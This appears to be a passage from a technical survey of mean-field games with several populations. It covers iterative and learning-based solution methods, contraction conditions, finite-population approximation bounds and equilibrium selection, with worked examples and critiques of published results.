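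Convergence proofs for fictitious play cover two main classes of game. Under monotonicity, which the two-place game satisfies, the proof is for a continuous-time version. In games with a potential, fictitious play is equivalent to the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method, which repeatedly moves towards the best point of a linear approximation. Guo and Laurière stress that convergence is not guaranteed for games in general.

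Online mirror descent adds up the value of each action over all rounds so far and applies the logit rule to the totals, instead of averaging distributions. It needs only the values of actions under the current policy, so it doesn't have to compute a best response. In the two-place game, if we start from even shares, add each round's payoff difference to a running total and use temperature 1, the shares after seven rounds are (0.663, 0.419).

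This method avoids the bias of the plain logit rule. While both places are in use, the totals stop changing only when the payoff differences are zero, which is the exact equilibrium condition. Perolat and colleagues used it for the predator-prey games described earlier. The known guarantees again depend on monotonicity, and the step-by-step version also needs suitable step sizes.

### A contraction test for several populations

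With two populations, an error in the forecast for one spreads to the other, so a test for convergence has to follow both errors. Aydın and Başar provide one for regularised games with finitely many states and actions. Two constants describe population j:

- K_j limits the response of transitions. An agent's next-state probabilities change by at most K_j if her state changes, by at most 2K_j if her action changes, and by at most K_j·δ if the distributions change by δ. All changes are sums of absolute differences.
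- L_j limits the response of costs in the same way.

Let ρ_j be the weight on the regularising term. The total effect of the distributions on population j is

w_j = K_j + K_j L̄_j / (ρ_j (1 − γ_j)), where L̄_j = L_j / (1 − γ_j K_j / 2).

The standalone K_j term is the direct effect on transitions, and the fraction is the indirect effect through incentives. A change in the distributions changes costs in all future periods, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ_j). The change in costs shifts the policy, by less if ρ_j is large, and the new policy shifts the population.

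Now compare two guesses, and let e_j be the difference between their distributions for population j. With these definitions, the result of Aydın and Başar says that after one round the differences e_1′ and e_2′ satisfy

e_1′ ≤ 1.5 w_1 e_1 + w_1 e_2,
e_2′ ≤ w_2 e_1 + 1.5 w_2 e_2.

The four coefficients form a matrix. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the long-run factor by which each multiplication scales the errors. If it is below 1, the errors eventually shrink to zero, although one of them may grow at first. With w_1 = 0.5 and w_2 = 0.1, errors of (1, 1) become at most (1.25, 0.25) after one round and (1.06, 0.16) after two. In the long run, these bounds shrink by about 18 per cent per round.

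For many populations, there is no general formula for the eigenvalues, but we only need to know whether the largest is below 1. If λ is the spectral radius and h a positive eigenvector with entries that add up to H, row j of the matrix says that

w_j H + (w_j / 2) h_j = λ h_j, so h_j = w_j H / (λ − w_j / 2).

Adding this up over j and dividing by H gives Σ_j w_j / (λ − w_j / 2) = 1. The left-hand side falls as λ rises, so λ is below 1 exactly when

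Σ_j w_j / (1 − w_j / 2) < 1 and every w_j is below 2.

One population passes if w is below 2/3. N similar populations pass only if w is below 1/(N + 0.5), which is 0.4 for two. With two populations, if w_1 = 0.5, then w_2 must be below about 0.29.

These limits are strict. Since w_j is at least K_j, two similar populations need K below 0.4 even if costs never change. Two agents who take the same action in different states must then have next-state probabilities that differ by less than 40 percentage points in total, out of a possible 200, so most of the current state's influence has to disappear at every step. In the two-place game the action determines the next state, so K is 1 and the test fails at any temperature, although the direct calculation showed that the loop converges whenever the temperature is above 0.56. The test is stricter than necessary here because it uses only the size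 of each effect and so has to allow for the worst combination.

Passing the test can also require so much regularisation that little of the original game remains. For example, two similar populations with K = 0.2, L = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 pass if ρ is above about 1.1, while the costs of any two state-action pairs differ by at most 0.3 per step. With entropy regularisation and two actions, an agent then chooses the better action with probability at most 55 per cent.

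### Long games and faster updates

For a game with a last step, the errors in different periods also affect each other. Two populations and 100 steps give a matrix with 198 rows and 198 columns, and it grows with the length of the game. Aydın and Başar replace it with a search over a single number r. Write c_j = K_j L̄_j / ρ_j and

V(r) = Σ_j [ (K_j + c_j)/r + γ_j c_j / (1 − γ_j r) ] / [ 1 − w_j / (2r) ].

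The loop eventually contracts, however long the game is, if V(r) is less than 1 for some r that is greater than every w_j / 2 and less than 1 divided by the largest discount factor.

To interpret r, suppose that the error in the forecast for period t is proportional to r^t. A round's error in one period depends on the error in the previous period, which is smaller by a factor of r, and on errors in later periods, which grow by a factor of r per period but which agents discount by γ_j. These two dependencies give the two terms in the first bracket. The second term comes from an infinite sum that is finite only if γ_j r < 1.

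With r = 1, this becomes the stationary test, so the test for games with a last step is never harder to pass. How much easier it is depends on how patient the players are. For two similar populations with constant costs, K must be below 0.4/γ, which is 0.44 if γ = 0.9 and 0.8 if γ = 0.5. The number s in the earlier bound on the gap between finite and infinite games can be any r above 1 that passes this test.

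One might hope to do better by updating one population faster, for example by letting population 1 settle completely before each update of population 2. With the error bounds above, population 1 settles if 1.5 w_1 < 1. Its response then feeds back on population 2, whose error changes per round by a factor of at most

1.5 w_2 + w_1 w_2 / (1 − 1.5 w_1).

This factor is below 1 exactly when (1 − 1.5 w_1)(1 − 1.5 w_2) > w_1 w_2, which is also the condition for simultaneous updates. Aydın and Başar prove the same equivalence for any number of populations and any order of updates. Their result concerns what such constants can guarantee, but they note that separate speeds can help in other systems. Separate speeds do not help in the two-place game, where letting population 1 settle first raises the lowest workable temperature slightly, from about 0.549 to 0.557.

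By the same theorem, the loop does not need to solve each agent's decision problem completely in every round. It converges under the same condition if each round applies the Bellman equation once and updates the distributions once.

### Methods that need neither contraction nor monotonicity

Light's method works for games in which agents respond to the population only through a few aggregate numbers, such as average wealth or total output. Suppose there is one such number, m, between a and b. We set m to the midpoint of the interval, solve the regularised decision problem, and find the long-run distribution that the resulting policy produces. If that distribution gives a lower value than m, we keep the lower half of the interval, and if it gives a higher value, we keep the upper half. The resulting value changes continuously with m and always lies between a and b, so the remaining interval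 always contains a solution. The method requires each policy to have only one long-run distribution, but the equilibrium need not be unique.

Describing two populations usually takes at least two numbers, such as x and y in the two-place game, so we can't find an equilibrium by repeatedly halving an interval. Light divides the range of possible values into small triangles, computes the implied values at the corners, and interpolates linearly between them. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one triangle contains a point whose interpolated values equal its own coordinates. For a regularised version of the two-place game, this method would find the resting point at any positive temperature without damping.

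The method needs a grid that grows quickly with the number of aggregates. With ten intervals per aggregate, the grid has 121 corners for two aggregates and almost 1.8 million for six. Light applies the method to an economy with two groups of households. Each household compares its wealth with the average of its own group, while wages and interest rates depend on the wealth of both groups.

Guo and Laurière describe an approach that computes an equilibrium by minimising the sum of the violations of the forward and Bellman equations and the weight that agents place on suboptimal actions. This sum is zero exactly at an equilibrium, so an algorithm can try to reduce it step by step. If the algorithm starts close enough to an equilibrium, and rewards and transitions are sufficiently smooth, the exploitability goes to zero. From further away, it may get stuck at a point where the sum is positive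 but no small change reduces it. Different starting points can lead to different equilibria, which is useful when there are several.

No method is likely to be fast for every game. Guo and Laurière note that computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite game is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. They also cite similar limits for broad classes of mean-field games.

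### Learning from simulation

All these methods can run without formulas for the rewards and transitions if a simulator can supply examples of them. Ghosh and Aggarwal proposed an early algorithm of this kind for two populations in 2020. It keeps the loop but replaces the exact best response with the policy gradient method described earlier. For fixed distributions, the algorithm

- runs each population's current policy for a random number of steps;
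- estimates the long-run value of the action it takes at the end;
- adjusts the policy to make that action more likely if the estimate is high.

The estimate comes from another simulated run, which stops after each step with probability 1 − √γ. The run reaches step t with probability γ^(t/2), and the algorithm multiplies the reward there by another γ^(t/2). The reward therefore has the correct weight γ^t on average, although the run is finite. With γ = 0.9, the run lasts about 18 steps on average. Once the policies have settled, the algorithm moves a sample of agents one step forward and counts them to obtain the new distributions.

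Ghosh and Aggarwal state that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium. Their proof assumes d1·d2 + d3 < 1 and requires the policy gradient method to find a best response. For the second condition, they cite a theorem from a paper whose title mentions only "(almost) locally optimal policies". A locally optimal policy need not be a best response, so this part of the proof has a gap.

They tested the algorithm on their computer-security model, with 100 defenders, 100 attackers and 11 possible states between 0 and 1. Besides the penalty described earlier, which depends on the gap between the two mean states, a defender loses 0.2 times her state at each step. She can act, which loses her another 0.5 and returns her to state 0 at the next step. If she doesn't act, her next state is equally likely to be any state from the current one upwards. The attackers have the same rules and losses. The algorithm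 learned nearly the same policy for both populations. Agents almost never acted below state 0.3 and always acted above 0.5.

The experiment is weak evidence that the algorithm finds two-population equilibria. Because the game is symmetric, the two mean states are nearly equal, so the penalty is almost zero and each agent faces nearly the same problem as she would alone. Theorem 1 does not cover the result either, because d3 is at least 1.5. If all defenders are at 0.2, the learned policy moves them to an average of 0.6 at the next step, and if all are at 0.6, it moves them to 0, so a gap of 0.4 becomes a gap of 0.6.

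Ghosh and Aggarwal do not report exploitability, and a hand calculation suggests that it was not zero. Returning to state 0 lowers an agent's expected next state by at most 1, and this advantage halves at every later step. Returning therefore saves at most 0.2 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.4, which is less than its cost of 0.5, so with the rewards as stated, the best response is never to act.

The simulation may have used a different scale for the states. The reported mean states, 3.955 for defenders and 3.997 for attackers, are possible only if states run from 0 to 10, which makes the penalty for vulnerability ten times as large. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best response would then be to act in every state. A threshold of 0.4, like the learned one, would be optimal for a discount factor of about one third, but the description of the experiment does not give the discount factor.

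Later work by Jeloka and colleagues gives stronger guarantees for any number of populations. They prove that entropy regularisation makes the loop a contraction under suitable conditions, and that a version of fictitious play drives exploitability to zero. Both results hold even for their risk-averse agents, whose worst-case objective makes the best response harder to compute. However, the results apply only to games where transitions do not depend on the distributions.

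Light's method also has a learning version, and it allows transitions to depend on the aggregates. At each corner of the grid, the algorithm learns the policy from simulated rewards and estimates the long-run distribution from a separate simulation. It runs further simulations only at the corners of the triangle that currently seems to contain a solution, and keeps its earlier estimates for the other corners. If the grid is fine enough, the result ends up as close as desired to some equilibrium of the regularised game.

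## What does the equilibrium say about finite populations?

Real populations are finite, so we need to know what a mean-field equilibrium implies for a game with N_1 and N_2 agents. Laurière distinguishes two kinds of result. An approximation result shows that if N_1 agents use the mean-field equilibrium policy π^1 and N_2 agents use π^2, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone, and that ε shrinks to zero as both populations grow. A convergence result shows that the Nash equilibria of the finite games approach a mean-field equilibrium as the populations grow. Neither result implies the other. Convergence is usually harder to prove, and it requires the finite games to have equilibria.

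### Why the mean-field policies nearly work

Suppose everyone uses the equilibrium policies in a game with finitely many states, actions and steps, where rewards and transition probabilities change at a bounded rate as the distributions change. If the actual shares at time t are close to z_{1,t} and z_{2,t}, the expected shares at t + 1 are close to z_{1,t+1} and z_{2,t+1}, by the forward equations. Agents move independently, so the actual shares in population j differ from the expected ones by an amount of order 1/√N_j. These errors accumulate from step to step, but over a fixed number of steps they stay of this order.

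Now let one agent of population 1 use another policy. She is only one of N_1 agents, so she changes each share in her own population by at most 1/N_1. Others may react to this change through the transition rules, but their reaction is also of order 1/N_1. She therefore faces nearly the same rewards as if both flows were fixed. Write V_N for her expected reward in the finite game and V for her expected reward against the fixed flows. For any alternative policy π′,

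V_N(π′) − V_N(π^1) = [V_N(π′) − V(π′)] + [V(π′) − V(π^1)] + [V(π^1) − V_N(π^1)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π^1 is a best response to the fixed flows. The other two brackets are small, so her gain is small. The same argument applies to population 2.

The argument assumes that agents follow equilibrium policies that depend only on their own state and the time. If a policy instead responds to the current distributions and jumps at z, a tiny sampling error could change everyone's behaviour at once.

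### How fast the error shrinks

In *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, Cont and Hu prove a bound for any number of populations under the assumptions above. Let w_j limit how strongly rewards and transition probabilities together respond to population j's distribution, and let N be the total number of agents. The error is at most a constant times

Σ_j w_j (1/N_j + 1/√N_j) + Σ_j √N_j / N.

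The constant depends on the number of steps, states and actions, the size of the rewards and the sum of the w_j. Agents may start from any positions, as long as the mean-field game starts from the actual shares.

If w_1 and w_2 are fixed, the error depends mainly on the size of the smaller population. With w_1 = w_2 = 1, 10,000 agents in population 1 and 100 in population 2, the expression is about 0.13. Making population 1 a hundred times larger lowers it only to 0.11, while doing the same to population 2 lowers it to 0.03.

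The small population matters less if its influence is proportional to its size. A hundred lorries among 10,000 cars have little effect on traffic if each takes up as much room as a few cars. With w_j = N_j/N, the expression is about 0.02 for the same populations.

Cont and Hu average the possible gains over all players, so their ε can be small even when players in a small population have large possible gains. However, the estimates in their proof bound the error for each player separately. These estimates imply that if the mean-field policies are optimal from every starting state, each player's possible gain is at most of order w_1/√N_1 + w_2/√N_2.

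In *Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control Problems*, Fujii proves that a continuous-time mean-field equilibrium with several populations exists under conditions like the following, and that under further conditions it is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the finite game. The drift must be linear in the agent's state and action, and the strength of the noise must be linear in her state and unaffected by her action. Costs must be smooth and convex in her state and action, and they may grow quadratically.

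Fujii's estimate relies on how quickly a random sample comes to resemble the distribution it is drawn from. If agents' states are points in a d-dimensional space with d above 4, the distance between the sample and the distribution can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d). With ten dimensions, reducing it tenfold could take 10 billion times as many agents. The rate is much better if agents respond only to averages, because the error in a sample average is of order 1/√N in any dimension.

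### Testing a published remark

Ghosh and Aggarwal bound the error for finite populations by "min O(1/N_i)". They cite earlier work for this bound but do not prove it. Taken literally, the bound means that one very large population is enough to make the error negligible.

The two-place game shows that this is false. Suppose everyone redraws their place every period at the equilibrium shares (0.66, 0.42). If population 2 is finite, each member must count herself in the crowd. The expected share of her population at L is 0.42 + 0.58/N_2 if she goes there, and the expected share at R is 0.58 + 0.42/N_2 if she goes there instead. Her payoff is therefore 0.16/N_2 higher at R than at L. The equilibrium policy sends her to L 42 per cent of the time, so she would gain about 0.067/N_2 per period by always going to R. With N_2 = 10, the total discounted gain is 0.06, however large population 1 is.

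The remark would be right for this example if it referred to the larger of 1/N_1 and 1/N_2, but even that version fails in general. The two-place payoffs are linear, so random fluctuations in the shares cancel on average. They do not cancel in Ghosh and Aggarwal's computer-security model, where the defenders' penalty is proportional to max(mean of z_1 − mean of z_2, 0). When the two means are equal, as they nearly are in the simulation, the penalty is zero in the limit. But with 100 attackers whose states have a standard deviation of 0.3, the attackers' mean fluctuates by about 0.03. The positive part of the difference then averages about 0.012 even with infinitely many defenders, and it falls only tenfold with 100 times as many attackers, which is a rate of 1/√N_2 rather than 1/N_2.

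Their convergence proof for the learning algorithm does not support the remark either, since it requires both N_1 and N_2 to be large.

### When one population stays small

If population 2 has only a few members, each of them may noticeably change z_2, and population 1 may respond. The optimality condition holds both flows fixed when an agent deviates, so it then no longer describes the decisions of agents in population 2.

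As an extreme case, suppose population 2 in the two-place game is a single firm that chooses a place and stays there, while population 1 remains a continuum. If the firm is in R, population 1 spreads out until its members get the same payoff in both places, at x = 0.45, and the firm gets −1.275 per period. With x fixed at 0.45, the firm would get −1.225 in L, so staying in R violates the ordinary optimality condition. But members of population 1 like to be near the firm and would follow it to L until x = 0.95, where it would get −1.475, so it should stay in R.

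Models with major and minor players describe such situations. A major player keeps its influence however many minor players there are, and Fujii gives a giant bank, a central bank and a monopolist as examples. Let x⁰ be the major player's state and z the distribution of the minor players, and let F(z, x⁰) be the next distribution according to the forward equation. The major player's Bellman equation is

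V⁰(x⁰, z) = max_a [ r⁰(x⁰, a, z) + γ Σ_{x′} P⁰(x′ | x⁰, a, z) V⁰(x′, F(z, x⁰)) ].

The distribution is now part of the major player's state, because the major player's position affects where the minor players go next. A minor player still takes the distribution as given. But the major player's random shocks do not average out, so the distribution depends on what happens to the major player, just as it would depend on a shock that hits everybody.

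A large population can have a similar effect if its members cooperate. Fujii notes that the effect of their common strategy does not fade as the population grows, so proving an approximation result then requires stricter assumptions.

### Grouping players who are all different

So far the members of each population have been identical. Firms in an industry rarely are, so a modeller has to decide which to treat as one population. Cont and Hu start from a game where each of N players may have her own rewards and transition rule. They divide the players into K groups, give everyone in a group the same average rewards and transitions, and solve the mean-field game with K populations. Each player then uses her group's policy in the original game. The possible gain from deviating, averaged over players, is at most the mean-field error above plus a heterogeneity error and, if the solution is not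 exact, the exploitability of the policies.

The heterogeneity error has a simple form when players differ only in a parameter θ_i of their rewards, such as a cost. If θ̂_k is the average parameter in group k, T the last time step and D the rate at which rewards change with θ, it is

2 D T √( (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{i in group k} |θ_i − θ̂_k|² ).

With many players, the heterogeneity error dominates, and the best partition into K groups minimises the squared distances to the group averages, which is the K-means problem from statistics. With fewer players, using more groups also makes the groups smaller, which increases the mean-field error. Cont and Hu write the joint choice of K and the groups as an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

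If the parameters are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best K groups are intervals of equal length. The square root in the formula is then 1/(√12 K), or 0.29 for one group and 0.14 for two. Using two groups therefore halves the error. Cont and Hu say it cuts the error to a quarter, but that is true of the squared error. With K equal groups, the mean-field error is of order √(K/N), so the total error is smallest when K grows in proportion to N^(1/3), as they also find. An industry with eight times as many firms therefore needs about twice as many groups.

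They also compare a one-population model with a two-population model when there are exactly two types of firm, which differ only in the cost of ordering raw material. Averaging all firms into one population causes a heterogeneity error that doesn't shrink as the number of firms grows. Using two populations removes this error but raises the mean-field error by up to 41 per cent. The two-population model therefore has the smaller error bound once there are enough firms, and the required number quadruples if the cost difference halves. Because these are upper bounds, its actual error might still be larger for a moderate number of firms.

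Differences in transition rules are harder to handle because the bound adds them up over players instead of averaging them. If each of 1,000 players has next-state probabilities that differ from the group's by 0.001 in total, the sum is 1. In a game of more than a few steps, the bound is then larger than any gain a player could make.

### Do the equilibria of finite games converge?

In the two-place game we can calculate how an equilibrium changes with the size of population 2. Keep population 1 a continuum and let everybody redraw their place in every period. For a finite N_2, members of population 2 are willing to use both places if

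((N_2 − 1)/N_2)(2y − 1) + x − 0.5 = 0,

and members of population 1 are willing if 2x − y = 0.9, as before. The solutions are

| N_2 | Population 1 in L (x) | Probability of L for each member of population 2 (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.413 |
| 100 | 0.660 | 0.419 |
| Infinite | 0.660 | 0.420 |

Li and colleagues prove convergence for their two-population portfolio game as N_1 and N_2 go to infinity. General theorems are harder to prove because players in a finite game can punish past deviations, which nobody in a continuum would notice. An equilibrium that depends on the threat of punishment may have no mean-field counterpart.

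Many convergence results therefore cover only Markov perfect equilibria, in which players respond to the current states of others but not to past behaviour. Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, prove such a result for one population in discrete time. Agents face a penalty for changing state quickly, and their policies may depend on the whole distribution. If the time steps are small and the game is short, the equilibrium is unique in both the finite game and the mean-field limit, and the finite-player policies converge to the mean-field policy. The bounds on step size and game length do not depend on the number of players.

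### One finite equilibrium, several mean-field ones

In longer games, the finite-population and mean-field versions can have different numbers of equilibria. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, study a game in which each player is in one of two states and prefers to be in the same state as the others. At each moment, her penalty is the fraction of other players in the opposite state, plus α²/2 if she tries to switch at rate α. Players also switch at random at rate η.

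The finite game has exactly one Markov perfect equilibrium, but the mean-field game may have many. With half of the players starting in each state, no final cost and η = 0.1, the even split is the only equilibrium for games of length up to about 1.8. A game of length 3 has three equilibria, the even split and, for each state, one in which the crowd gathers there. A game of length 10 has seven, including some in which the crowd gathers in one state and later shifts to the other. If η is at least 0.5, random switching breaks up any crowd, and the even split is the only equilibrium at every length.

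A large finite population that uses the policy from any of the seven equilibria is at an ε-Nash equilibrium with a small ε. But the finite game has only one exact equilibrium, so most of the seven are of little use for predicting how the finite game is played. Hajek and Livesay prove that if the path of the finite equilibrium converges to a predictable path, and η is positive, then the limit is a mean-field equilibrium. They conjecture, with evidence but no proof, that the possible limits are the stable mean-field equilibria, meaning those that repeated rounds of forecasting and responding return to after a small disturbance.

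Whether finite games rule out any equilibria also depends on how the players move. In the one-shot game with α = 1 and β = 2, where players cannot respond to each other, the even split and the two equilibria with everybody in one place all remain equilibria for any finite numbers of players. If everyone is in L, a player who leaves loses the company of the other population. If everyone tosses a coin, both places give the same expected payoff. Höfer and colleagues find the same contrast in finite dynamic games, which may have several Markov perfect equilibria in discrete time but have only one if the time steps are short enough.

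*Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) gives a more exact answer for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, characterising the limits of finite Nash equilibria as the solutions of a single control problem. This supports choosing equilibria by their potential, as in the earlier example with β = 2, where the potential ruled out the even split. The theorem does not cover other games.

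### Selection by small mistakes

Other refinements discard equilibria that do not survive small disturbances. The idea comes from Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand", which requires an equilibrium to be robust when players occasionally choose any possible strategy by mistake. Graber applies it in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium* (2025) to games in which agents care about only one number summarising the final distribution. Graber adds random noise to the game, lets it shrink to zero, and keeps the equilibrium that remains. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games* (2026) proposes a version for a broader class of games and gives an example in which only one of two equilibria survives.

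Graber also uses the mean-field game to discard equilibria of the finite game. In one example, players on a line want to move one unit to the left if they expect the others' average final position to be negative, and otherwise want to stay. Suppose that 50 players start at 2 and 51 at −1. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and so is everyone moving. In a third equilibrium, the 50 move to 1 and the 51 stay at −1, so the final positions add up to −1. For a player at 1, the others' positions add up to −2, so she is right to move. For a player at −1, they add up to 0, so he is right to stay.

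This split remains possible with more players, but its limit is not a mean-field equilibrium. In a continuum, leaving oneself out of the average makes no difference, so everyone sees the same average and has the same incentive. Graber suggests rejecting such equilibria because they require the population to split into two factions with different expectations. The example works only because the incentive jumps when the average crosses zero. If the incentive changed continuously and stayed bounded, the equilibria of the finite games would approach mean-field equilibria.
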